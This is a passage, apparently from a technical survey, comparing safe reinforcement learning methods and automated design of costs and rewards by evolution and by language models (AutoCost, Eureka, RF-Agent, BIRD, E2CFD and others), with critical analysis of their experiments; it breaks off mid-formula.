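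PPO-Lagrangian has a different weakness. It multiplies the gradient of the cost by a weight, but that gradient is zero in a batch without violations. Only the reward then changes the policy, however large the weight has grown.

Newer learners have the same trouble. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, trained ten existing learners with a limit of zero in Safety Gymnasium, the maintained successor to Safety Gym, and compared them with their own learner. The table gives some results from two of the harder tasks. "Safe reward" is the average reward when every episode with a violation counts as zero.

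| Learner | Point robot: episodes without violation | Point robot: safe reward | Car robot: episodes without violation | Car robot: safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 47% | 1.3 | 45% | 1.2 |
| CPO | 86% | −1.3 | 82% | −0.73 |
| SB-TRPO | 68% | 1.6 | 66% | 1.4 |

No learner exceeded 89% on either task, and the ones that came closest earned negative reward, which means the robot did worse at reaching goals than if it had stayed where it was.

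CPO earns so little reward because of its recovery step. When no nearby policy seems to meet the limit, CPO ignores the reward and makes the update that lowers the cost fastest. Wagner and colleagues built a small example in which this keeps CPO from ever reaching the best policy. In warehouse terms, suppose a doorway leads to a corridor where turning left risks hitting somebody and turning right delivers the parcel. The best policy is to enter and turn right. But while the robot still sometimes turns left, the fastest way to lower its expected cost is to stay away from the doorway, so CPO never makes entering more likely. SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve only a fraction of the largest available cost reduction, 75% in the main experiments, and uses the remaining freedom to improve the reward.

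### Remedies tried by hand

He et al. first tried setting the cost limit below zero, which is stricter than the zero violation they wanted. CPO came close to zero violation at a limit of −0.1 and reached it at −1, but lost a great deal of reward. PPO-Lagrangian behaved much as it had with a limit of zero.

The formulas of the two learners account for this difference. CPO makes an ordinary update, one that considers reward, only if

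$$J_c(\pi_k)-d\;\le\;\sqrt{2\delta\, b^\top H^{-1} b}.$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the current policy, $b$ is the gradient of its cost, and $H$ is a matrix that measures how much a change in the weights alters the policy. The left side is the excess over the limit, and the right side is the largest reduction that CPO's linear approximation predicts from one update. With $d=-1$ and a cost that is never negative, the excess is always at least 1. As violations disappear, $b$ shrinks, and so does the right side. CPO is then stuck in its recovery step and stops optimising reward, which agrees with He and colleagues' explanation. PPO-Lagrangian maximises $J_r-\lambda(J_c-d)$. The gradient of this with respect to the policy does not depend on $d$, so a lower limit changes only how fast $\lambda$ grows.

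Next they tried to give the learner a signal outside the hazards. Let $D_t$ be the robot's distance from the nearest hazard at step $t$. They tested three costs:

$$D_{t-1}-D_t,\qquad \max(D_{t-1}-D_t,\,0),\qquad \mathbb{1}[D_{t-1}-D_t\ge 0].$$

The signed cost, on the left, is the telescoping cost described earlier. Neither learner reached zero violation with it, because it subtracts cost when the robot moves away from a hazard. A robot that moves one metre closer to a hazard and back again, five times, has a total cost of zero.

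Taking the maximum with zero removes the negative costs, so the same robot now accumulates a cost of 5. Under this cost, CPO quickly converged to zero violation but with lower reward, while PPO-Lagrangian got close to zero violation with satisfactory reward. The cost is very strict because it penalises any approach to a hazard, even from far away. A robot can hardly reach a goal on a floor with several hazards without approaching one of them, so a learner that kept its cost at exactly zero would have to give up most useful routes.

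The last cost gives a penalty of 1 for every step that brings the robot closer. As He and colleagues write the formula, it also penalises standing still. With this cost, CPO reached zero violation and PPO-Lagrangian nearly did, but both lost so much reward that the policies were of little use. None of the three costs gave both learners zero violation and good reward, and the cost that suited PPO-Lagrangian best harmed CPO. This sensitivity to the learner, along with the labour of designing costs by hand, led He and colleagues to automate the design.

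### The search

AutoCost tackles the bilevel problem given earlier, with the limit at zero. In practice the program cannot compute the best policy under the combined cost $c+c_\theta$, so it uses whatever policies the two learners reach. It ranks candidates by

$$\tfrac12\Big[\bar C\big(\pi_\theta^{\text{CPO}}\big)+\bar C\big(\pi_\theta^{\text{PPO-L}}\big)\Big],$$

where $\bar C$ is the average benchmark cost per episode after training, and $\pi_\theta^{\text{CPO}}$ and $\pi_\theta^{\text{PPO-L}}$ are the policies that CPO and PPO-Lagrangian learn under $c+c_\theta$. Training both learners on every candidate doubles the computation, but it discourages the search from selecting a cost that suits only one of them.

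They considered scoring the policies on the combined cost but decided against it. The combined cost would have been a poor fitness score, because the search could have lowered it by making $c_\theta$ small everywhere.

The searched cost is a very small neural network. Its inputs are eight readings from the robot's simulated lidar, a ring of sensors that measure how close the nearest obstacles are in each direction. These feed four hidden units $h_1,\dots,h_4$, and the output is

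$$c_\theta(x)=\sigma\big(v_1h_1(x)+\dots+v_4h_4(x)+v_0\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The four hidden units each have eight weights and a bias, and the output adds five more parameters, for a total of 41. He and colleagues chose the sigmoid $\sigma$ to stop the cost from going negative, after their experience with the signed distance. They also left out every sensor unrelated to obstacles, such as the one that detects the goal. This keeps the search space small, but it also relies on human knowledge of what matters for safety, so their description of the result as fully automated, with no expert knowledge, is slightly overstated.

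The search starts with 50 networks whose parameters are random. In each stage, the program trains both learners under each network and ranks the networks by the score above. The top five (10%) become the parents of the next 50. The program makes each child from a single parent, either by adding standard normal noise to the parent's parameters or by multiplying them by random factors from a fixed range.

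At first, the program ranks candidates by the benchmark cost and ignores reward. Once more than 10% of a population reaches zero violation, that cost can no longer separate the best candidates, so the program picks the five with the highest reward. This rule is sensible, since a robot that never moves would also have zero violation. But from then on, a candidate gains nothing by keeping the robot farther from the hazards than zero violation requires.

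The search ran for seven stages. No candidate in the first stage reached zero violation, but later populations contained more and more that did. Each stage trained two learners for each of 50 candidates, making 700 trained agents in total. The search took 54.1 hours on one machine with a 32-core processor and two graphics cards. The machine could train half a population at a time, and each round of training in this task took 3.8 hours, so the fourteen rounds account for nearly all of the time. The search needed only a modest amount of computing because the robot and its floor are so simple.

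He and colleagues chose the candidate with the highest reward from all those that had reached zero violation at any stage, and named it IC4SRL, for "intrinsic cost for safe RL". Selecting a winner this way may make it look better than it is, but by how much is a separate statistical question.

Evolution can also improve safety without changing the cost. *Exploring Safer Behaviors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Marchesini, Corsi and Farinelli, 2022) keeps Safety Gym's cost and mutates the policy instead. At intervals during training, the program makes altered copies of the policy and keeps those with at least as much reward and no more cost than the original. From these it chooses the copy that least often breaks three hand-written rules, for example that a robot with a hazard close in front must turn or reverse. Unlike AutoCost's selection, this one uses a measure of safety besides the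 benchmark cost. However, it improves only one policy, whereas a cost found by search can be reused to train another robot.

### Other tasks, obstacles and robots

The search that produced IC4SRL used one task and one robot. He and colleagues then used IC4SRL, unchanged, to train new agents in five other environments. Three kept the same robot. In the first, solid pillars replaced the hazards, and the robot incurred a cost of 1 for each step in contact with a pillar. In the second, the robot had to push a box to the goal among hazards, and in the third it did the same among pillars. The other two environments kept the original task but used more complicated robots: a car with two driven wheels, and a four-legged robot called Doggo with three joint controls in each leg.

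With the searched cost, both learners converged to zero violation in the three environments with the original robot and in the one with the car. Without it, neither did so in the three environments with the original robot. With Doggo, only PPO-Lagrangian reached zero. CPO never learned to collect meaningful reward with Doggo, with or without the searched cost, so it had no useful behaviour to make safe. The searched cost therefore succeeded in nine of ten combinations of learner and environment, each tested over five random seeds. CPO's failure with Doggo contradicts the abstract, which reports zero violation "in all environments".

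Nine out of ten is good evidence that the cost is not overfitted to the exact layout, task and body used in the search. But the environments have a lot in common. In each of them, the robot's lidar detects the obstacles directly, and the cost network receives eight readings of the same form whether the obstacle is a hazard or a pillar. A rule that amounts to "keep away from whatever the obstacle lidar detects" would pass all these tests.

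He et al. name two limits of their experiment. They searched with only two learners, and another learner might need a more conservative cost. They also describe IC4SRL as tied to the features of Safety Gym. For both, they suggest running AutoCost again for the new learner or environment. This is reasonable as engineering advice, but someone would have to write a new benchmark cost for the new search to score against.

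The cost function found by the search also lowered the reward that both learners earned. The AutoCost paper calls this a trade-off between safety and performance and describes the resulting rewards as comparable with the baselines.

### A wider margin

When He and colleagues mapped IC4SRL over the floor around one hazard, the cost was high in the ring just outside the hazard, in effect adding a safety margin. An engineer could have added one by hand, so they compared IC4SRL with hand-made costs whose margins were 1.25, 1.5, 1.75 and 3 times the original size. IC4SRL and the threefold margin each reached zero violation with both learners, but IC4SRL earned much more reward.

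They suggest that the difference in reward comes from the selection rule, which favours high reward once violations have been eliminated. That seems right, and it points to a weakness in the comparison. The search chose among 350 candidates, partly for reward, while the hand-made method had only four settings, with a large gap between 1.75 and 3. If the multiple applies to the radius, a threefold margin closes off nine times the area of the hazard itself, which probably explains why the robot reached fewer goals. A margin of 2 or 2.5 might have been enough for zero violation with much less loss of reward. The violations at stake were also small. The scale on the plot for PPO-Lagrangian with the different margins goes up to only 0.12 per episode.

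He and colleagues also argue that a hand-made margin requires the size of each hazard and the robot's exact distance from it, while the searched cost needs only lidar. This is a substantial advantage for a real robot, but it matters less in the simulator, which must compute those distances anyway to supply the benchmark cost.

### Pressure on the learner or a map of danger

He and colleagues also removed the benchmark cost and trained both learners only on IC4SRL, the searched cost. These agents committed far fewer violations than agents trained on the benchmark cost alone, but they still committed some. If IC4SRL fully described where the danger lies, training on it alone should have eliminated violations.

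He et al. point out that the search only tested the sum of the searched cost and the benchmark cost. Evolution therefore selected a supplement to the benchmark cost rather than a replacement for it. The searched cost never had to be high inside a hazard, because the benchmark cost already was.

In the other experiment, He and colleagues recorded the combined cost during training with a limit of zero. The benchmark cost quickly fell to zero, but the combined cost stayed above the limit with both learners. Their plot shows the combined cost on a scale from 0 to 40 per episode.

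The combined cost could not have reached zero, because a sigmoid is positive for every input and so adds to the cost at every step, wherever the robot is. No policy therefore satisfies the constraint $J_{c+c_\theta}(\pi)\le 0$, and the inner problem in the bilevel formula, read strictly, has no solution. The learners still keep updating the policy to lower this cost, even though it can never reach the limit.

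Under PPO-Lagrangian, the weight on the cost therefore rises at every update until training ends. Wagner and colleagues note that when the cost limit is zero, the weight can never fall, even with an ordinary cost. But an ordinary cost lets the weight stop rising once violations stop, and the gradient it multiplies vanishes. With the searched cost, the weight keeps growing and the gradient remains, because $c_\theta$ still varies from place to place when no violation has occurred.

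CPO is also permanently over its limit, as it was when the limit was negative, but the gradient $b$ no longer disappears. The excess may therefore sometimes be small enough for an ordinary update, which takes reward into account. This may be why CPO kept more of its reward with IC4SRL than with a limit of −1, although He and colleagues do not report how often CPO used its recovery step.

IC4SRL therefore seems to work more as steady pressure on the learner than as a description of danger. If its values described danger and zero were the acceptable level, every point on the floor would be unacceptable. The map shows that the pressure is directed away from hazards, which is surely part of why it works. A constant cost would raise $\lambda$ just as reliably, but it would give the robot no reason to move away from anything.

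An added cost of a more descriptive kind already existed. *Constrained Policy Optimization* had used one in 2017, under the name cost shaping:

$$c^+(s,a,s')=c(s,a,s')+\Delta(s,a,s').$$

There, $\Delta$ is a learned model's estimate of the probability that the agent will enter an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. The model is updated throughout training, so $\Delta$ can fall towards zero as the policy becomes safer, and a low combined cost means that the predicted risk is low. In simulated running tasks, this extra term made up for almost all of CPO's approximation errors, though CPO had nearly satisfied its limits without it. An engineer can check $\Delta$ against how often the agent enters unsafe states, but the value of IC4SRL has no comparable meaning, because the search selected that function only for the policies it produced.

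A simple experiment would help to show whether IC4SRL prevents violations through its shape or through the pressure of a permanent excess over the limit. One could subtract its lowest value, so that open floor had zero cost, and train the agents again with the limit at zero. The shape would be responsible if violations stayed at zero, and the permanent excess if they returned. He and colleagues report no such run, so the pressure account remains an inference from the formulas and the plot.

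### A rival diagnosis: learners underestimate future cost

He and colleagues concluded that a proper cost function is the key to zero violation. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, attribute violations to the learner instead. Most safe learners train a cost critic, a network that predicts future cost from a given state, and they found that its predictions are too low.

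The argument starts from random errors in the predictions. Suppose two actions both lead to a true future cost of 10, and the critic's estimate for each is equally likely to be 8 or 12. A learner that wants to reduce cost picks the action with the lower estimate. Both estimates are 12 only a quarter of the time, so the lower one averages $\tfrac14\cdot12+\tfrac34\cdot8=9$. Each estimate is correct on average, but the one the learner acts on is too low. In general, for random errors $\varepsilon_a$ that average zero,

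$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_a\,(Q(s,a)+\varepsilon_a)\big]\;\le\;\min_a Q(s,a),$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the true future cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$. The critic then uses such estimates as targets when it learns about earlier states, so the error spreads backwards along the robot's path. A route past a hazard looks cheaper than it is, and the reward makes it attractive.

Gao and colleagues checked this for CPO and for PID Lagrangian, a version of the Lagrangian method with a steadier rule for changing the weight. They averaged the true cost over 1,000 episodes and compared it with the critic's prediction. In both methods, the critic consistently underestimated the cost during training.

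Their remedy, called MICE, gives the agent a memory of unsafe states. It compresses each state in which the agent incurred a cost into a shorter list of numbers $f(s)$ and stores it. The added cost in a new state depends on how close that state is to its ten nearest neighbours in the memory:

$$c^I(s)=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{\xi}{\lVert f(s)-f(s_i)\rVert^2+\xi}},\qquad \xi=0.001.$$

Each term is 1 when the states coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. MICE trains the critic on $c+\beta c^I$ and adjusts $\beta$ during training. $\beta$ tends to rise when the critic's estimates are too low and falls when they are too high. A discount factor in the update also shrinks $\beta$ over time, so the added cost fades out and the critic can converge to the true cost. IC4SRL, by contrast, stays fixed during training and its effect does not fade.

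Gao and colleagues tested MICE on four Safety Gym navigation tasks and four tasks in which simulated bodies run under a speed limit. MICE exceeded the cost limit much less than the learners they compared it with, at similar or better reward, and the critic's error came close to zero. They report no constraint violations in the speed-limit tasks, but the cost limit in these tests was 25, so agents could still break the speed limit as long as the average cost stayed below 25. Gao and colleagues tried a limit of zero in only one environment, where they say the policy complied. Most of their evidence is about how far learners overshoot a generous limit during training, whereas He and colleagues had asked why violations remain after training under a strict one.

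One ablation of MICE bears on AutoCost. It replaced the memory-based cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. All three constants did worse than MICE, and 5 produced more violations than 3, so making the cost estimate larger did not by itself make the agent safer. If the same holds for AutoCost, the permanent excess over the limit cannot fully explain its results, and the shape of IC4SRL around the hazards must matter a good deal.

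The two methods are more alike than the diagnoses behind them. Both add a nonnegative cost that is high near places where the robot has violated, or could violate, a constraint. According to Gao and colleagues, IC4SRL raises the predicted cost near hazards, where the critic had set it too low. The same effect would explain AutoCost's success even if its cost function did not describe danger any better. He and colleagues did not measure their critics' errors, so their results fit this explanation as well as their own.

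Underestimation by the critic is probably not the full explanation either. The version of SB-TRPO in the table above has no critic and adds up the costs that occurred in each episode, so it cannot have this bias, yet about a third of its episodes still contained a violation. Wagner and colleagues also tried a version with a critic. At the same setting it was less safe and earned more reward, but raising the required cost reduction slightly, from 75% to 80% of the maximum, made its safety and reward about the same as those of the version without a critic. They attribute the remaining violations partly to rare cost signals and noisy gradients estimated from a limited number of episodes, which affect all the learners. *CSPO* adds that in Lagrangian methods, where a small change of policy changes the cost sharply, the standard update can overshoot the limit and then oscillate around it.

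A searched cost can compensate for all of these faults at once, since the search selects costs only by the final count of violations. But nobody can tell from that count which fault the cost corrects. If an engineer replaces the learner with one that has a better critic or less noisy gradients, a cost that evolved to offset the old errors may be too strong, too weak or unnecessary, and the engineer can find out which only by running training again.

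## Rewards and costs written by language models

Eureka (Ma et al., 2023) uses a language model to propose changes to reward programs, whereas genetic programming makes such changes at random. Most later systems are variations on Eureka.

### The Eureka loop

Eureka starts from a short task description and the source code of the simulated environment. A script extracts the code that defines the state and action variables and leaves out any existing reward. The language model (GPT-4 in the main experiments) receives the description and the extracted code with some general advice, and writes 16 reward functions in Python. Some of them crash, but the samples are independent, so if each had a 70% chance of failing, all 16 would fail only about 0.3% of the time. On every task that Ma and colleagues tried, at least one program in the first batch ran.

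The inner loop trains a policy under each working program, and the outer loop measures each policy's fitness score $F$. With $l$ for the task description, $M$ for the environment and $A_M$ for the learner, one round is

$$R_1,\dots,R_{16}\sim\text{LM}(l,M,\text{feedback}),\qquad R_{\text{best}}=\arg\max_k F\big(A_M(R_k)\big).$$

Eureka gives the language model more feedback than the fitness score. Each reward program must return the components of the reward as well as their total. For a robot hand that turns an object, the components might be a bonus for matching the target orientation, a bonus for keeping the fingertips close to the object, and a penalty for spinning it too fast. Eureka records the value of every component and the fitness score at intervals during training, then puts these numbers in the next prompt with the code of the best reward. The fitness score alone would show only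 that the policy was poor. But if the fingertip bonus hardly changed during training, the learner probably got little from it, and the language model can rescale or rewrite it.

The language model then writes 16 new versions of the best reward. It may change a coefficient, replace a formula or add a component. Ma and colleagues ran five searches of five rounds each per task, training up to 400 policies.

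Eureka wrote rewards for 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. On 83% of the tasks, its rewards beat those written by the experts who had built the benchmarks, and the average normalised improvement was 52%. The learner's settings came from the benchmarks and suited the experts' rewards, so the comparison did not favour Eureka. When the prompt gave only the fitness score, without the values of the reward's components, the average score on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%. Two rounds of 16 rewards did better than a single round of 32, so the gains did not come from sampling alone.

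Most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the experts' rewards. A few correlated negatively with them and still produced better policies.

In all these tests, the benchmark supplied the fitness score. Ma and colleagues point out that such a score may not match what people want. For a humanoid learning to run, they replaced the automatic feedback with a person's descriptions of what was wrong with the gait. The resulting humanoid ran a little slower than the one from the ordinary search, but its gait was more stable, and most of the 20 people who compared videos of the two preferred it.

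### Better use of past candidates

Eureka's prompt includes only the best reward from the latest round, so after a bad round, the next one starts from a worse reward than the search has already found. *R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) aims to fix this weakness. Several systems keep a longer memory of earlier rounds.

Hazra and colleagues designed REvolve, published in 2025, for tasks such as driving, where good behaviour is hard to put into a formula. REvolve keeps several separate populations of rewards. As *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes it, the language model mutates or combines existing rewards, and a new one joins its population only if its fitness is at least the population's average. To determine fitness, people watch pairs of videos and choose the better behaviour, and the Elo system used in chess turns their choices into ratings.

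Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, store every reward in a tree, in which each one hangs below the reward it came from. To decide which reward to develop next, the program starts at the root and repeatedly moves to the child $s$ with the highest value of

$$\tilde Q(s)+\lambda\left(\sqrt{\frac{2\log(N_{\text{parent}}+1)}{N(s)}}+\tilde v(s)\right).$$

$\tilde Q(s)$ reflects the benchmark scores of that reward and its descendants, rescaled between 0 and 1. $N(s)$ counts visits, so the square root favours less-visited branches. The last term, $\tilde v(s)$, comes from the language model's estimate of how likely the reward is to produce an expert policy. This estimate helps guide the search on hard tasks, where the first rewards often all score near zero. The weight $\lambda$ shrinks as the search goes on, so the benchmark scores gradually matter more than the estimate.

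The language model receives one of five instructions for the chosen reward: change its structure, adjust its weights, borrow parts from high-scoring rewards elsewhere in the tree, reason about the sequence of changes that led to it, or write a deliberately different reward.

With GPT-4o and 80 rewards per search, RF-Agent averaged 2.68 on seven tasks, against 2.03 for REvolve and 2.00 for Eureka. On this scale, 0 is the result of training directly on the benchmark's score and 1 is the result of training on the expert's reward. More than half of RF-Agent's average comes from one task, in which a robot arm opens a cabinet. On that task, training on the expert's reward scored 0.11 and training on the benchmark's score scored 0.04, so dividing by that small difference turns RF-Agent's 0.79 into almost 11. Without this task, RF-Agent's lead is much smaller, with averages of about 1.34 for RF-Agent,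 1.19 for Eureka and 1.11 for REvolve.

R2E keeps the five best rewards so far and gives the language model three roles: proposing unusual rewards, making cautious repairs to the best reward, and combining good rewards. Over the search, it shifts its 16 samples per round from the first role towards the other two. In tests by Chang and colleagues, R2E averaged 2.49 on six tasks and RF-Agent averaged 2.15, with the cabinet task again contributing more than half of R2E's total. Both papers ran REvolve with the benchmark's score in place of human judgements, so neither tested REvolve's main idea.

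### Cheap scores before expensive ones

Another way to improve the search is to train fewer policies. *EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) searches for rewards for robots that move through crowds, in three stages. The first stage trains no policies. A fixed rule ranks recorded runs, placing success above progress and progress above collision. Each candidate reward ranks the same runs by the total reward it would have given them, and its score is the rank correlation between the two rankings. A generation takes minutes on an ordinary processor. The second stage briefly trains small policies under the surviving rewards, and the language model revises the reward code in response to several measures of the policies' behaviour. Only the third stage uses full training, for a few rounds.

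The table gives results for crowds in which people's behaviour varied at random. CrowdNav++ is an existing navigation method with a hand-written reward. CARD is a Eureka-like system that writes one reward per round and first checks whether that reward ranks recorded successes above failures. The last column gives the intrusion time ratio, the share of time the robot spends in places people are about to walk into.

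| Method | Success | Collision | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdNav++ | 89.35% | 7.88% | 4.18 |
| Eureka | 86.71% | 10.03% | 7.26 |
| CARD | 91.35% | 6.12% | 7.20 |
| EvoNav | 93.22% | 4.47% | 7.71 |

EvoNav's robot had the fewest collisions, but it got in people's way almost twice as much as the robot with the hand-written reward. Zhao and colleagues treat this intrusion as a secondary measure, and the first-stage rule does not include it, but it might matter a lot for a warehouse robot that passes people all day.

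### Models as judges

These automated searches all need a score that someone has already defined. RDA, another 2026 system, instead uses a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. The model splits the instruction into subtasks and rates frames from each policy's video against every subtask. The reward whose policy gets the best average rating goes into the next round. RDA is motivated by the observation that searches guided by a success rate can select policies that reach the goal but ignore the rest of the instruction.

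Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, applied a similar idea to a racing game. Their instruction was to win races while obeying the rules of motorsport and showing good sportsmanship, for which no formula exists. In each of four rounds, a language model wrote ten rewards and the system trained agents under five of them. A vision-language model then compared the agents in pairs, using video and driving data. The system converted these choices into a strength $b_i$ for each agent with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that

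$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{e^{b_i}}{e^{b_i}+e^{b_j}}.$$

A person watched the strongest agent and wrote comments for the next prompt.

The judge agreed with human experts on 74% of pairs, close to the 79% on which the experts agreed with one another. Its agreement fell to 63% when it had only video, which was all the experts had. Human comments still improved the searches. Ma and colleagues ran ten searches with human comments and ten with comments written by a language model, using the same judge in both. They called a final agent valid if it spent no more time in collisions or off the track than the worst of five agents trained on the game's expert-designed reward. All ten agents from the searches with human comments were valid, compared with three of the ten from the searches with model-written comments. Three of the agents from the searches with human comments also finished higher on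 average than the expert-designed agent, compared with one of the others.

A filter that discarded rewards that disagreed with the judge's earlier choices was meant to save training time. It probably contributed little, because it predicted results clearly better than chance only after about 100 comparisons, and each round supplied just ten.

*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) describes LEARN-Opt, a system in which a language model writes programs to measure behaviour instead of judging it directly. The model reads descriptions of the robot and the task, proposes a measure of success, and writes one program to compute it and another to rank candidate rewards by it. It does this three times, and the three analysers choose the best reward by majority vote. The analysers stay the same for the rest of the search, so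 later rounds need no new judgements from the model.

Cardenoso and Caarls ran LEARN-Opt and Eureka ten times on each of five tasks, using a small, cheap language model. Averaged over the ten runs, the final rewards from each system did worse than the environment's original reward on all five tasks. The best of LEARN-Opt's ten runs beat the original reward on three tasks, and on most tasks it matched or beat Eureka's best. However, Cardenoso and Caarls identified the best run with measures they had written by hand, such as forward speed or distance from the target. An engineer without such a measure would have ten rewards, most of them probably poor, and no tested way to choose between them.

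### A controlled comparison

These papers use different models, learners and budgets, and each reports that its own method performs best. In October 2026, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduced BIRD, a benchmark that rebuilds published methods from shared parts. It compared six of them on 21 simulated robot tasks: Eureka, REvolve, RF-Agent, RDA, CARD and R* (an extension of Eureka that also refits the numbers in each reward). Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward. All methods used the same learner within each group of tasks, and each search trained 40 policies, except CARD's, which trained four.

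REvolve, again run without human raters, did best in three of the four groups of tasks, and RDA beat it in the fourth. The other differences were too small to rank the methods consistently, except that CARD did worse than the rest. It trailed by much less than would be expected with a training budget a tenth the size.

The BIRD researchers then tested 30 individual design choices by switching them on in Eureka, RDA and CARD on nine tasks. Four clearly helped:

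- testing the policy from the point in training when it earned most under its own reward, instead of the final policy
- giving the language model a summary of the feedback
- using task success as the fitness score
- keeping the last four turns of the conversation in the prompt

Two of Eureka's main ideas, showing the model the environment's source code and giving it feedback on each component, were among the 26 choices without a clear benefit. Feedback on component values had seemed important in 2023. Newer models may need less help, but the tasks and measures also differ, and BIRD did not vary the model that wrote the rewards.

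The team also built two methods of its own, ERA-U and ERA-S. It started from RDA and tried 24 configurations on four tasks, changing one choice or a small group of choices at a time. The last configuration, ERA-U, beat RDA by 0.21 in task success on those tasks. It added five simple choices, such as having the model describe its design before writing the code and replacing the current best reward only when a new one beats it. ERA-S is the same method but uses the benchmark's own reward instead of the vision-language judge. ERA-S ranked first and ERA-U second over all 21 tasks.

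ERA-U's searches never use the benchmark's score, but the researchers did use that score in designing ERA-U, when they compared configurations by task success. They therefore repeated the ranking without the seven tasks used in development, and the two methods still came first and second. This tests the search method on held-out tasks, though all the tasks come from public benchmarks that the language model may have seen in training.

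Nineteen of the 24 configurations checked whether each reward scored an expert policy higher than a random one. None of the roughly 600 candidates failed. Rewards written by a current language model nearly always pass such a basic test, so it does little to distinguish good rewards from bad ones.

### Revision does not recover the benchmark's reward

If a search keeps improving the score, one might expect its rewards to become more like the benchmark's own. BIRD tested this with a distance called EPIC. The calculation first removes any potential-based shaping from both rewards, since such shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. It then takes the correlation $\rho$ between the two rewards over a set of transitions and computes

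$$D=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

A distance of 0 means that the two rewards have the same best policies, and unrelated rewards are about 0.7 apart.

On ten tasks in which a robot arm handles objects, the best rewards from Eureka, RDA and CARD were at a distance of about 0.2 from the benchmark's reward, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.92. The Gran Turismo method's rewards were at a distance of about 0.3. The language model came this close without seeing the benchmark's reward. But over five rounds of revision, the average distance rose slightly for all four methods. It rose significantly in ten of the 40 combinations of method and task and fell significantly in only one. On four tasks with simulated bodies, the rewards from Eureka and RDA again moved away from the benchmark's, those from the Gran Turismo method stayed at about the same distance, and only CARD's moved closer, mostly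 on two tasks where its first rewards had been close to random.

Closeness did not predict success either. Its correlation with the benchmark score was −0.08 in the first set of tasks and 0.08 in the second. This fits the older finding from the food-and-water world that the best reward for a learner may differ from the designer's score. It matters for safety because an engineer cannot tell that a search is going well from its rewards becoming more like a trusted one. The measured distances may also understate how much the rewards differ. The transitions came from competent policies, so two rewards that agree on them may still disagree in states that only a badly behaved robot would reach.

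### Costs by the same method

The first system in which a language model wrote safety costs seems to be that of Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *E2CFD*. They define a cost design problem by analogy with the reward design problem of Singh and colleagues: given a CMDP, a learner $A$ and a fitness score $F$, find the cost function $C$ that maximises $F(A(r,C))$. For an ordinary cost limit $d$, they suggest

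$$F(\pi)=\begin{cases}J_r(\pi) & \text{if } J_c(\pi)\le d,\\ -n & \text{if } J_c(\pi)>d,\end{cases}$$

where $n$ is a large number. They use the same letter for the cost in this score and the cost under design. The score makes sense only if it refers to the original cost, because otherwise a cost of zero everywhere would meet any limit.

A search begins with candidate costs written by a language model and by people. The model works from descriptions of the task and the safety requirement, along with the original reward and cost code. People write their candidates quickly, without much tuning. A program removes candidates with syntax errors, and a person removes those that clearly contradict the safety requirement. Mixing the two sources makes the search more robust, but the results then do not show how much the language model contributed.

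E2CFD adds each cost to the reward as a penalty and trains the agent with PPO, an ordinary learner rather than a constrained one. The inner loop therefore has no limit to enforce, so the penalty must be large enough to deter violations. This is close to the fixed penalty per violation described earlier, except that the search chooses the penalty's size along with the cost's shape.

The program then combines the candidates instead of picking one. If the costs $f_1,\dots,f_K$ receive normalised scores $s_1,\dots,s_K$, the new cost is

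$$f^w=\sum_{i=1}^{K}s_i f_i.$$

The agent trains again under this weighted cost. If the result is the best so far, the weighted cost goes back to the language model as the starting point for the next batch. Averaging limits the effect of a single bad candidate, but it can also weaken a useful penalty that only one candidate includes. Suppose three costs have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the third penalises entering a narrow gap between two hazards. The combined cost keeps a fifth of that penalty, which may be too little to keep the robot out of the gap.

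To save time, E2CFD can stop training with each candidate cost function after a set number of rounds and score the unfinished policy. This favours cost functions under which an agent learns quickly, which may not be the ones that make it safest in the end.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on a Safety Gym task in which a small robot drives to a goal past hazards. The table shows the proportion of episodes in which the robot reached the goal, the number of hazard exposures per episode, and training time relative to plain PPO. The language model wrote both fitness scores being compared, A and B.

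| Method | Evaluation | Fitness score | Completion rate | Hazard exposure | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | late | none | 1.000 | 0.220 | 1.000 |
| E2CFD | late | A | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.597 |
| E2CFD | early | A | 1.000 | 0.023 | 1.084 |
| E2CFD | late | B | 0.867 | 0.013 | 1.792 |
| E2CFD | early | B | 1.000 | 0.039 | 1.114 |

With score A and late evaluation, the robot always reached the goal and never entered a hazard. Early evaluation cut the time by about a third, but the robot then entered a hazard roughly once every 43 episodes. With score B and late evaluation, the robot failed to reach the goal in 13% of episodes and still entered hazards occasionally. The zero hazard rate in the table therefore depended on which of the two model-written scores the search used. Wang and colleagues recommend trying different scores for different needs. That requires comparing the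 resulting policies by another measure, and they used completion and exposure rates they had defined themselves.

The hazards also stood in the same places throughout. Wang and colleagues fixed them so that the costs would be easier to interpret and every layout would be solvable. But a cost that reads the robot's coordinates could then simply encode where the hazards are on this one floor, and a test on the same floor would not reveal this. AutoCost's network could not memorise a floor because it received only lidar readings. E2CFD had fewer violations than five standard safe learners when the limit was ten. When the limit was zero, it came closest to zero violations among the methods that still did the task. These results are encouraging for a fixed layout, but they do not show how the costs would perform on a new one.

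### A deliberately conservative cost

Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, present PROCO, which uses a model-written cost to learn only from recorded data that contain almost no violations. If a supervisor stops the warehouse robot whenever it is about to hit somebody, the recordings will include moments when the robot is two metres from a person and moving too fast to brake in time, but no collision follows. A learner trained only on the labels treats those moments as safe.

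Xue and colleagues call such states safe but infeasible. Let $h(s)$ be positive in unsafe states and zero or negative elsewhere. The value

$$V_h^*(s)=\min_\pi\,\max_{t}\,h(s_t),\qquad s_0=s,$$

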